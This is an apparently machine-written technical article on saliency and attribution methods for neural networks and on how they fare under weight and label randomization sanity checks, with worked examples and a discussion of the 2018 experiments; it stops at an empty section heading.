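# Which attribution methods pass randomization sanity checks, and how the results change between convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers

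## The attribution methods and the two randomization tests

An image classifier turns an array of pixel values into one score per class, but the scores don't show which pixels produced them. Attribution methods address this by computing an attribution map, an array the size of the input that scores how much each pixel (or each token, in a text model) mattered to one output of the model. Many papers call it a saliency map, and people usually view it as a heatmap. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) mentions a study that used an attribution method to locate evidence for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

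Attribution maps are hard to check because there is no known correct map to compare them with. If the map for a photograph of a bird highlights the bird, a viewer may find it convincing even though the network may have relied on the branch. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a person who judges a map by eye sees the image and the label but not the model, so the judgement mostly measures whether the map matches the person's expectations.

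In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared attribution maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Some of the maps from Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, looked strikingly similar to the filter's output. A picture can therefore look like a good explanation and contain no information about the network. They proposed destroying what the network has learned, by scrambling its weights or its training labels, and checking whether the map changes.

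### Gradients and their relatives

Write $x$ for the input and $S(x)$ for the score of the class in question, taken before the final conversion to probabilities. The simplest map is the gradient,

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x},$$

which measures how fast the score changes when one pixel changes slightly. The entries have signs, though many implementations throw them away. In the original version for colour images, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe it, each pixel gets the largest absolute value over its three colour channels.

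Gradient-times-input multiplies each entry by the pixel value:

$$E_{\text{g}\times\text{i}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x},$$

where $\odot$ means entry by entry. It approximates how much the score owes to each pixel being at its present value instead of zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, observed that the multiplication improves the look of the maps substantially. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, added a caution: it is unclear how much of the extra sharpness is just the sharpness of the original image.

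Integrated gradients starts from a baseline $\bar{x}$, often an all-black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the input:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x-\bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla S\big(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)\, d\alpha .$$

The entries add up to $S(x)-S(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness. The averaging helps when the score has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example $S(x)=1-e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$, where the gradient is only about 0.034 even though moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raised the score by about 0.993. Integrated gradients returns the full 0.993. The factor multiplying the gradients, $x$ in gradient-times-input and $x-\bar{x}$ in integrated gradients, is called the input multiplier. It copies the image into the map whatever the network does, and much of the later dispute concerns this effect.

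SmoothGrad adds random noise $g_i$ to the input $N$ times and averages the resulting maps:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x+g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

The map $E$ inside the sum is usually the gradient, but any other method can replace it. Sarpong and Commey note that averaging signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, but the average of their absolute values is not the gradient of any such model.

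Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Most of the networks in question use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The ordinary gradient passes backward through a ReLU only where the unit was active. Guided backpropagation also deletes every negative value on its way back:

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[f^{l}>0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1}>0]\;R^{l+1},$$

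with $f^l$ the activations of layer $l$ and $R^l$ the backward signal. The pictures are crisp. The price, as Wang and colleagues remark, is that the method cannot identify anything that counted against the class.

Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids $A^k$, one for each feature the layer responds to. It averages the gradient of the score over each grid to get a weight for that feature, then adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

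$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{GC}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big),$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. The result is a coarse map of regions, which software enlarges to the size of the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this enlarged map, entry by entry, with the guided backpropagation map, $E_{\text{GC}} \odot E_{\text{GBP}}$, to recover fine detail.

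### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It treats the output score as a quantity to hand back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Let unit $i$ have activation $a_i$ and send $z_{ij}=a_i w_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, whose total input is $z_j=\sum_i z_{ij}+b_j$ with bias $b_j$. The basic rule gives every unit a share in proportion to its contribution:

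$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j .$$

When $z_j$ is close to zero the shares blow up. The epsilon rule prevents that by replacing the denominator with $z_j+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)$, at the cost of losing a little relevance at each layer. The alpha-beta rule separates positive contributions from negative ones:

$$R_i = \sum_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^{+}} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^{-}}\right)R_j, \qquad \alpha-\beta=1,\ \beta\ge 0 .$$

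Each fraction sums to one over the lower units, so the condition $\alpha-\beta=1$ keeps the total constant. Bach and colleagues wrote a plus sign before $\beta$ and required $\alpha+\beta=1$, which is the same rule with the sign of $\beta$ reversed. Setting $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ gives the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) found this setting more stable than $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ on the deeper of two networks. They also showed that under some conditions it is equivalent to a repeated Taylor expansion, known as deep Taylor decomposition.

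Guided backpropagation and most of the LRP variants belong to one family, modified backpropagation, because they replace the backward rule of the gradient with another. The basic rule is the exception. On a ReLU network without biases it gives exactly gradient-times-input, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose the relevance of every unit in one layer is its activation times its gradient, $R_j = a_j\,\partial S/\partial a_j$. This holds at the output, where the relevance is the score itself. An active ReLU has $a_j=z_j$, so the two cancel in the basic rule, and an inactive one contributes nothing. What remains is

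$$R_i = a_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j} = a_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i},$$

and the argument repeats down to the pixels.

Shrikumar and colleagues and Ancona and colleagues prove the equality for ReLU networks with biases, keeping the bias in the denominator $z_j$. An implementation that drops the bias loses the cancellation, so Sarpong and Commey can also be right to list biases as a case where the equality fails. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the score. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) uses this to derive that the gradient-times-input entries sum to the score. For the same reason, the gradient stays constant along the line from a black image to the input, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives the same map.

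*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) repeats the derivation for linear layers and notes that the gradient route has a practical advantage because it avoids division and therefore doesn't need a somewhat arbitrary $\varepsilon$.

### The two tests

The weight randomization test replaces some or all of a trained model's weights with random values and compares the model's attribution maps from before and after.

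1. Compute the map for an image and a class with the trained network.
2. Replace weights with fresh random draws. Adebayo and colleagues used a bell curve with its tails cut off, and reported that a uniform distribution led to the same findings.
3. Compute the map again for the same image and class.
4. Score how similar the two maps are, and average over many images.

Step 2 can be done in three ways. Complete randomization randomizes all layers at once. Cascading randomization starts at the output layer and adds one layer at a time down to the input, which gives a curve of similarity against depth instead of a single number. Single-layer randomization randomizes one layer and leaves the others as trained, to isolate how much the map depends on that layer. Adebayo and colleagues randomized Inception v3 in 17 blocks of layers and reset the biases and normalization variables along with the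 weights.

Starting the randomization at the last layer makes the test demanding, because that layer decides which features count for which class, and randomizing it alone already ruins the prediction. Sixt and colleagues state that a method that ignores the last layer cannot explain the prediction faithfully.

The label randomization test corrupts the training data instead of the weights. The tester shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labeled 7, and trains a second network of the same architecture on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained their networks to memorize the shuffled labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training set while accuracy on new images stayed at chance. The tester then computes maps for the same test images with both networks and compares them. The second network is trained, but on labels with no real relation to the images. If a map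 for a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map explains nothing about the link between scan and diagnosis. The test requires a second training run, and the 2018 experiments covered only small networks on two simple image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing).

### Scoring the similarity of two maps

A method passes if its map changes substantially and fails if the map stays nearly the same. The 2018 paper used four scores to measure this change.

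Two of them are versions of Spearman's rank correlation. Rank all $n$ pixels in each map from lowest to highest, let $d_p$ be the difference between the two ranks of pixel $p$, and compute (if there are no ties)

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_p d_p^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

The rank correlation is 1 for the same order, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for a reversed one. The signed comparison ranks the values as they are. The absolute comparison drops the signs first, so a pixel that counted strongly for the class and now counts strongly against it still ranks high. The right choice depends on how the heatmap is used, and the absolute comparison suits someone who only looks at where it is bright.

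The structural similarity index (SSIM) measures how alike two images look. It slides a small window over both maps, 5 pixels wide in the 2018 experiments, and compares the means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ of the two patches:

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is the score, and noise in the maps can distort it. The last score uses histograms of gradients, where "gradient" means a change of brightness across the map and has nothing to do with the network. It divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records how strongly brightness changes in each direction within a cell, and correlates the two sets of records. It responds to outlines.

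To check the zero point of these scales, Adebayo and colleagues compared real maps from 50 ImageNet images with random noise. All four scores were within 0.005 of zero, as they should be for noise. But this test is lenient for methods that multiply by the input, because two such maps of one image both contain that image as a factor, even when the networks have nothing in common.

### A worked example with two inputs

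A two-input model, $S(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, is enough to illustrate all of this. With invented weights $w=(1,-3)$ and the input $x=(4,1)$, the score is $4-3=1$.

The gradient is $(1,-3)$ for every input, so SmoothGrad gives the same result. Gradient-times-input is $(4,-3)$. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline is also $(4,-3)$, because the average of a constant gradient is that constant. In a linear model, the method always returns $(x-\bar{x})\odot w$. The 2018 paper mistakenly gives $(x-\bar{x})\odot w/2$ at this point because it differentiates with respect to $x$ instead of the point on the path, which introduces an extra factor $\alpha$. The halved values violate completeness, since they sum to half the score. The mistake does not affect anything else in that paper, because halving every entry does not change the ranks.

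The basic LRP rule also gives $(4,-3)$. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, the epsilon rule gives $(3.2,-2.4)$, which adds up to 0.8 because the stabilizer absorbs a fifth of the score. The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ gives $(2,-1)$. The z-plus rule gives $(1,0)$, so the second input gets no attribution even though it lowered the score by 3. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM don't apply here because there are no ReLUs or convolutional layers.

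Cascading needs at least two layers, so suppose the lower layer multiplies the inputs by $(2,1)$ and the upper layer weights the results by $(0.5,-3)$. The products of these weights, input by input, are the weights above. The new random weights are $(-1,1)$ for the upper layer and $(5,2)$ for the lower layer.

For the label test, suppose the model learned from two examples, the input $(4,1)$ with label 1 and the input $(-1,1)$ with label −4. The weights $(1,-3)$ fit both exactly. Swapping the labels changes the exact-fit weights to $(-1,0)$. The table compares each altered model with the trained one, listing the signed rank correlation first and the absolute one second.

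| Model | Gradient | Signed, absolute | Gradient-times-input | Signed, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | (1, −3) | | (4, −3) | |
| Upper layer random | (−2, 1) | −1, −1 | (−8, 1) | −1, +1 |
| Both layers random | (−5, 2) | −1, −1 | (−20, 2) | −1, +1 |
| Lower layer random only | (2.5, −6) | +1, +1 | (10, −6) | +1, +1 |
| Labels swapped | (−1, 0) | −1, −1 | (−4, 0) | −1, +1 |

This example illustrates the procedure but proves nothing about real networks, because with two inputs a rank correlation can only be 1 or −1, and other random draws would fill the table differently. In the right-hand column, the first input ranks highest by absolute value in every row because it is four times as large as the second. The same gradient-times-input maps pass the cascading and label tests on the signed comparison but fail them on the absolute one. In the fourth row, scrambling only the lower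 layer changed the numbers but not their order. Two inputs are too few for SSIM and the histogram score, which need patches of pixels.

### Three kinds of network

The experiments cover three main kinds of architecture. A plain convolutional network such as VGG-16 is a single chain of layers, so all information passes through every layer. Each convolutional layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output and is followed by a ReLU. Occasional pooling layers shrink the grid, and a few fully connected layers at the end produce the class scores.

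A residual network such as ResNet-50 adds skip connections, which carry a block's input unchanged past its layers. A block computes $h+g(h)$, where $h$ is the input and $g$ is a short stack of convolutional layers. The block's derivative is the identity matrix plus the derivative of $g$, so part of the backward signal bypasses the block's weights.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector, or token. Its layers alternate between attention, which mixes information among tokens using weights computed from the tokens themselves, and small networks that process each token separately. Skip connections bypass both. The usual activation function is a smooth variant of the ReLU, and the only convolutional layer may be the one that cuts up the image. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM therefore need adapting, and the proof that basic LRP equals gradient-times-input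 no longer covers the whole network.

### What a pass is worth

A map that stays the same when the weights are randomized cannot help anyone find a fault in those weights. Passing is therefore necessary, at least for any use that depends on what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues say that users should reject a method if it is insensitive to something their task depends on. A method that fails may still reflect the architecture, which is occasionally of interest.

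The map should change under randomization, but requiring a random network's map to be empty would be too strict. Random filters still respond to the structure of an image, so a faithful map of a random network may well show some of that structure. Mucsányi and colleagues cite a convolutional network with random weights that reaches about 4% accuracy on the 1,000 ImageNet classes once a single linear layer is trained on top, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

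A method can pass both tests and still be worthless. For example, a method could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and return the resulting noise. Any change to the weights would change the map completely, so the method would pass both tests with ideal scores. Catching it requires a different kind of check, such as an occlusion test, which covers the highest-scored regions and measures how far the model's output falls.

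There is also no agreed threshold between pass and fail. The 2018 study reported that the gradient and Grad-CAM passed and that guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed, but researchers have interpreted its results differently for methods with an input multiplier. Sarpong and Commey list gradient-times-input and integrated gradients as passing both tests, while Mucsányi and colleagues examined the same pictures and found the two methods "not so convincing".

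## The 2018 experiments on Inception v3 and small networks

Most claims that an attribution method passes or fails the sanity checks go back to the experiments that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2018. Their four clear verdicts were that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass, and that guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM fail. Three of these need qualifying, because a bug in the code affected both failing methods, and Grad-CAM passes on some similarity scores but not on others. The verdict on the plain gradient reversed what the same group had reported in an earlier short paper.

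### Networks, images and calibration

The largest experiment used a widely distributed pre-trained version of Inception v3, which includes the correct class in its top five predictions for 93.9% of ImageNet test images. Most of its layers sit in blocks that apply filters of several sizes in parallel. The cascade had 17 steps, starting with the layer that produces the class scores, moving down through 11 of these blocks and ending with five plain convolutional layers next to the input.

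The two small networks classified MNIST digits and Fashion MNIST clothing. One was a convolutional network with two convolutional layers (32 and 64 filters, each 5 by 5 pixels), pooling after each, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. It reached 99.2% accuracy on MNIST. The other was a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolutions and connects every unit to every unit in the layer below. It had layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units and reached 98.7%. Any behavior that comes from convolution should be absent from the perceptron, so comparing the two networks is useful.

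A fourth network, Inception v4, estimated children's ages in months from bone X-rays from a challenge run by the Radiological Society of North America. Adebayo and colleagues used it only to compare guided backpropagation maps before and after complete randomization.

To calibrate their four similarity scores, they compared noise maps with each other and with real maps. All scores were close to zero except the histogram score for noise from a uniform distribution, which reached 0.078. Small positive values of the histogram score therefore mean little.

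They also rescaled every map to the range from −1 to 1, which discards its overall magnitude. If randomization shrank every entry of a map by a factor of 1,000, all four scores would be the same as if the map had not changed. For integrated gradients, this would hide a real change, because completeness links the size of the entries to the model's output.

The earlier short paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the sampling details. Its curves average over 200 images per dataset, and the ImageNet images come from 10 very different classes, including banjos and scuba diving. Before randomization, Inception v3 classified 97% of images from these classes correctly.

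### Results of the weight tests

The gradient map changed substantially under cascading randomization. On Inception v3, its signed rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

In the short paper, by contrast, Adebayo and colleagues found that the gradient's rank correlation declined at first and then stayed remarkably consistent as they randomized the middle blocks. They concluded that trained and untrained networks produce similar maps. They conjectured that the maps depend mainly on low-level features, which the architecture supplies even when the weights are random.

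The short paper used a single rank correlation and does not specify whether it kept the signs. The longer paper reported signed and absolute rank correlations separately and added SSIM and the histogram score. Both papers used the same network and gradient method, so the most likely reason the result changed is the way they compared maps. The gradient method passes most clearly when the comparison keeps the signs.

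People often count SmoothGrad as passing along with the gradient, but the 2018 paper's summary names only the gradient and Grad-CAM as passing the checks. The paper plots SmoothGrad maps throughout the cascade, but its only explicit statement that they change substantially concerns the label test. In the signed comparison for Inception v3, the curves of the gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients coincide, and the paper does not list SmoothGrad among them. There is reason to expect SmoothGrad's curve to differ, because averaging over noisy copies of the input removes much of the pixel-level noise that makes two gradient maps disagree, so any smoother structure they share has more effect on the comparison.

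Whether gradient-times-input and integrated gradients passed depended on the similarity score. In the paper's main example, an image of a junco, the bird's outline remained recognizable after several blocks were randomized. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and the histogram score reflected this resemblance, but the signed rank correlation dropped to about zero, as it did for the plain gradient. The two methods therefore differed from the gradient only on scores that ignore signs or respond to outlines. Researchers later disagreed about whether a change of sign is enough to pass.

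Adebayo and colleagues looked for the source of the resemblance by using two unrelated random vectors, $u$ and $v$, in place of the gradients of two unrelated networks. They multiplied an ImageNet image $x$ entry by entry with each vector and compared $x\odot u$ with $x\odot v$. The products were still similar because the image dominated both.

A short calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 80% of the pixels are exactly zero, which is roughly true of an MNIST digit. In both products those pixels are tied at the bottom of the absolute ranking, and the other 20% fill the top in unrelated orders. With ranks scaled to run from 0 to 1, the zero pixels have rank 0.4 and the others average 0.9, around an overall mean of 0.5. The rank correlation is then

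$$\rho_{\text{abs}} = \frac{0.8\,(0.1)^2+0.2\,(0.4)^2}{0.8\,(0.1)^2+0.2\,(0.4)^2+0.2\cdot\frac{0.2^2}{12}} \approx 0.98,$$

where the last term in the denominator is the spread of ranks within the nonzero pixels. The signed rank correlation of the same two products is zero on average, since their signs are unrelated. On sparse images like these, a high absolute correlation is therefore almost guaranteed for any method that multiplies by the input.

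One reviewer of the conference submission by Adebayo and colleagues thought the sparsity was the real issue. Multiplying by the input gives the value zero a special role. That makes some sense for digits, where zero means no pen stroke, but in a photograph black is no more special than gray or white. The reviewer expected that large enough noise would destroy the correlation on ImageNet. The published version reports the experiment on ImageNet images, where the input still dominates.

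The paper reports that guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps did not change on any architecture or dataset, however much of the network was random. In the X-ray example, the guided backpropagation maps from the trained Inception v4 and from the same network with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

Randomizing one layer at a time gave results consistent with the cascade. The guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same whichever layer was randomized, even the first convolutional layer, which reads the pixels directly and which every backward signal must pass through. The image remained visible in the gradient-times-input and integrated gradients maps.

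### Why Grad-CAM responds, and why SSIM misses it

Grad-CAM maps changed as soon as the top of the network was random, and the formula explains why. In Inception v3, only an averaging step and one fully connected layer lie between the last convolutional layer and the class scores. If $v_k$ is the weight that connects feature $k$ to the chosen class, the score is

$$S = b + \sum_k v_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\frac{v_k}{Z} \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha_k=\frac{v_k}{Z}.$$

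The channel weights $\alpha_k$ are the weights of the last layer divided by a constant. The first step of the cascade randomizes those weights, so Grad-CAM mixes the feature grids $A^k$ in random proportions, although the grids are unchanged.

For example, take two features on a grid of two cells, with $A^1=(2,0)$ and $A^2=(0,2)$. If the trained weights are $v=(1,-1)$, then $\alpha=(0.5,-0.5)$, the weighted sum is $(1,-1)$ and the positive part is $(1,0)$, so the map highlights the left cell. With random weights $v=(-0.5,1)$, the weighted sum is $(-0.5,1)$ and the map $(0,1)$ highlights the right cell. If both random weights were negative, the map would be empty. In networks with several layers above the last convolution, the gradient passes through all of those layers, so the channel weights depend on each one.

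By SSIM, however, Grad-CAM did not look sensitive at all. On Inception v3, its curve clustered at the top of the plot with those of guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that Adebayo and colleagues rejected, so anyone judging by the SSIM plot alone would have to reject Grad-CAM too.

The likely reason is that the maps are coarse. For Inception v3, Grad-CAM computes an 8 by 8 grid and enlarges it to 299 by 299 pixels, so each cell is about 37 pixels on a side. The SSIM window is only 5 pixels wide, so it covers a nearly flat patch almost everywhere. When both patches are flat, the variance and covariance terms are zero and the second factor of the SSIM formula equals 1. Where both maps are zero, which is common because Grad-CAM keeps only the positive part, the first factor is also 1. Two maps that highlight different regions can therefore have a high average SSIM.

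The Grad-CAM pictures visibly change while SSIM drops only slightly, whereas the integrated gradients pictures looked alike even though their signed rank correlation dropped.

### The bug in the guided backpropagation code

The first doubts about the two guided methods came from a reviewer of the submission by Adebayo and colleagues. The draft described guided backpropagation as setting activations to zero, when it actually sets gradients to zero, and the reviewer asked whether the implementation was correct. The reviewer also noticed that the guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, so it should be zero wherever Grad-CAM is zero. In one example, Grad-CAM gave the top left corner zero weight, but the guided Grad-CAM map was not zero there.

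Two years later, Sixt and colleagues found that their own guided backpropagation maps differed from those in the 2018 paper. In a footnote, they report confirming a bug in the original implementation that made the guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps remain identical for early layers, which are near the input and which the cascade reaches last.

The finding that guided backpropagation does not depend on the upper layers still stands, because Sixt and colleagues reproduced it with other code. They randomized the last layer of VGG-16 and found the maps unchanged. Three of the 2018 authors and one new coauthor later repeated the cascading randomization on the same architecture and made a narrower claim. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) reports that guided backpropagation and several related methods are invariant to the weights of the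 higher layers.

A third piece of evidence predates the discovery of the bug. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left everything above it random, which is the same intervention as stopping a cascade partway. With trained weights up to the start of the fifth and last group of convolutional layers, the guided backpropagation map of a tabby cat looked almost the same as in the fully trained network. Whether the dense layers, which turn features into class scores, were random or trained made no visible difference.

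Nie and colleagues found that the maps can change. As they left more of the convolutional layers random, more of the background reappeared in the maps. They also randomized single layers in an otherwise trained network. A random first convolutional layer made the map blurry, a random layer in the third group gave a clean map with much of the background, and a random layer in the fifth group gave a clean map without the background. In the 2018 paper, by contrast, the maps stayed almost unchanged whichever layer was random.

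In a VGG-16 with completely random weights, guided backpropagation reproduced the fine detail of the whole input image, while the plain gradient gave noise. This happens because guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image instead of explaining the decision. The trained network's map shows only the parts of the image that its filters let through, so the trained and random maps are related but not the same. If the faulty code also produced the X-ray comparison, the near-perfect match there is probably exaggerated.

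The result on the perceptron is harder to trust. Nie and colleagues attribute the reconstruction partly to local connections, meaning that each convolutional filter covers only a small patch. In their experiments, guided backpropagation on a random fully connected network produced noise. That network had 4,096 hidden units and took photographs of 224 by 224 pixels as input. MNIST digits have only 28 by 28 pixels, so some reconstruction with 2,500 units is plausible, but it is implausible that the map would stay unchanged.

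Guided backpropagation still fails the weight randomization test, because the last layer determines the class and the map does not depend on that layer. Nie and colleagues and the two 2020 papers did not run cascading randomization on Inception v3, so they provide no corrected curves for that network.

The case against guided Grad-CAM is weaker. The method multiplies a Grad-CAM map, which responds to the top layer, by a guided backpropagation map, which does not. In a correct implementation, randomizing the top layer must therefore change at least which regions are bright, because the product is zero wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero. The reported absence of any change contradicts the method's definition. The verdict still holds for the fine texture inside the bright regions, which inherits the insensitivity of guided backpropagation and so carries little information about the class.

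### Networks trained on shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues ran the label test only on the small networks, and their main example is an image of the digit 0 from the MNIST test set.

Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially when the network was trained on shuffled labels. Grad-CAM maps also changed, breaking up into more disconnected regions. Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients maps changed sign in many places but kept the shape of the digit, so an analyst could easily mistake the shuffled-label network's map for a legitimate explanation. This effect was strongest on MNIST, where the background is zero, and weaker on Fashion MNIST.

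Guided backpropagation's map changed visibly in this test, a milder failure than in the weight test. But the map for the network trained on shuffled labels still gave positive attribution to most of the digit and would probably look plausible to a viewer, so the paper counts the result as a failure.

Another reviewer of the submission by Adebayo and colleagues questioned the logic of the random-label test. A network that memorizes arbitrary labels must still tell the images apart, and it may do so using the same features that help classify them. A faithful map could then highlight the same pixels in this network as in one trained on the true labels. The reviewer agreed that one would hope to see some difference, but still wanted a thorough discussion of the point after the paper was revised. I find this objection fairly convincing for digits, where nearly all the information lies in the strokes.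 A method that highlights the strokes in both networks is not clearly wrong unless it also gives them the same signs.

Passing this test is also weak evidence that a method can detect smaller labeling errors. In the 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels of a network that distinguishes birds from dogs. For individual training images, they compared the maps from a network trained with the correct label and one trained with the wrong label. The SSIM between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method they tried, including the gradient and SmoothGrad. SSIM is only one measure of similarity, and it can overstate how similar some maps are. Still, it seems that a map can change when every label is shuffled but stay nearly the same when a single label is wrong.

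The same paper tested whether people benefit from methods that respond to the weights. In a study with 54 participants, some saw predictions from a dog-breed classifier whose top layer was random, along with attribution maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. These participants firmly rejected the model because the predicted breeds were wrong, and rarely because of the maps.

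### Why an untrained convolution draws edges

The 2018 paper compared attribution maps with the output of an edge detector, which would fail both tests by construction. Measured by SSIM, the maps most similar to that output came from guided backpropagation and its variants, which also barely responded to randomization. Adebayo and colleagues also set everything in an image except its edges to zero and recomputed the maps. For guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked much like the old ones.

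To explain where the edges come from, they analyzed the simplest convolutional network they could. It applies one 3 by 3 filter $w$ to a gray image $x$, passes the result through a ReLU and adds everything up:

$$l(x)=\sum_{i,j}\text{ReLU}\big((w*x)_{ij}\big), \qquad (w*x)_{ij}=\sum_{k,m=-1}^{1} w_{km}\,x_{i-k,\,j-m}.$$

Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. Pixel $x_{ij}$ contributes to the nine filter outputs around it, and only the active ones pass a gradient back. Away from the border of the image this gives

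$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k,m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}.$$

The image therefore affects the gradient at a pixel only by determining which of the nine units around it are active. In a uniform region this pattern is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern can differ from its surroundings, and the edge then stands out in the map, even if the weights are untrained.

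By contrast, the gradient of a linear model with random weights is white noise for any image. The edges appear only when the model has both a ReLU, which makes the gradient depend on the image, and a small sliding filter, which repeats the same local computation at every position.

A numerical example with a single row of pixels illustrates the mechanism. The invented filter $w_{-1}=2$, $w_0=1$, $w_1=-2$ gives the output $2x_{i+1}+x_i-2x_{i-1}$ at pixel $i$. The brightness falls from 6 to 1 in the middle of the row, and the row continues beyond each end at that end's brightness.

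| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter output | 6 | 6 | 6 | −4 | −9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient-times-input | 6 | 6 | 18 | 12 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma=2$ | 0.84 | 0.84 | 2.02 | 1.80 | −0.56 | −0.43 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

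The gradient is 1 in both flat regions, even though one is six times as bright as the other, and differs from 1 only at the four pixels around the edge. Gradient-times-input multiplies the gradient by each pixel's brightness, so its values are six times as large in the brighter region. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the same values as gradient-times-input because this network has no biases.

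SmoothGrad replaces each zero or one with the probability that the unit is active when noise is added to the input. For noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, this probability is $\Phi\big((w*x)_i/(\sigma\lVert w\rVert)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\lVert w\rVert=3$ here. The edge becomes softer but remains the most prominent feature.

The example also shows a gap in the argument. If the brightness rises from 1 to 6 instead, every filter output is positive, every unit is active and the gradient is 1 along the whole row, so the edge does not appear. The same happens with a weak edge, such as a fall from 6 to 5. A single filter therefore marks only some edges. The dozens of filters in a real first layer will, if random, together respond to edges in most directions, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues raised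 a similar objection, calling the analysis hand-wavy because the maps from the one-layer network did not strictly imitate an edge detector, for instance in the vegetation in front of a lighthouse. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that a similar principle may hold for stacked layers.

A second reviewer agreed that the maps show edges but argued that they may be describing the network correctly, because a one-layer convolutional network with pooling is little more than an edge detector. This seems right to me. Edges in a map are a problem when the trained network relies on something else, and we can't tell whether it does by looking at the map.

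Another reason not to treat edges as a sign that a method fails is that guided backpropagation and the plain gradient return exactly the same map in this one-layer network. Guided backpropagation deletes only negative values, and the signal that reaches each ReLU from above is always 1, so there is nothing to delete. The two methods differ only in deeper networks, where guided backpropagation removes the negative values that arrive from above.

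## Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, on images and on text

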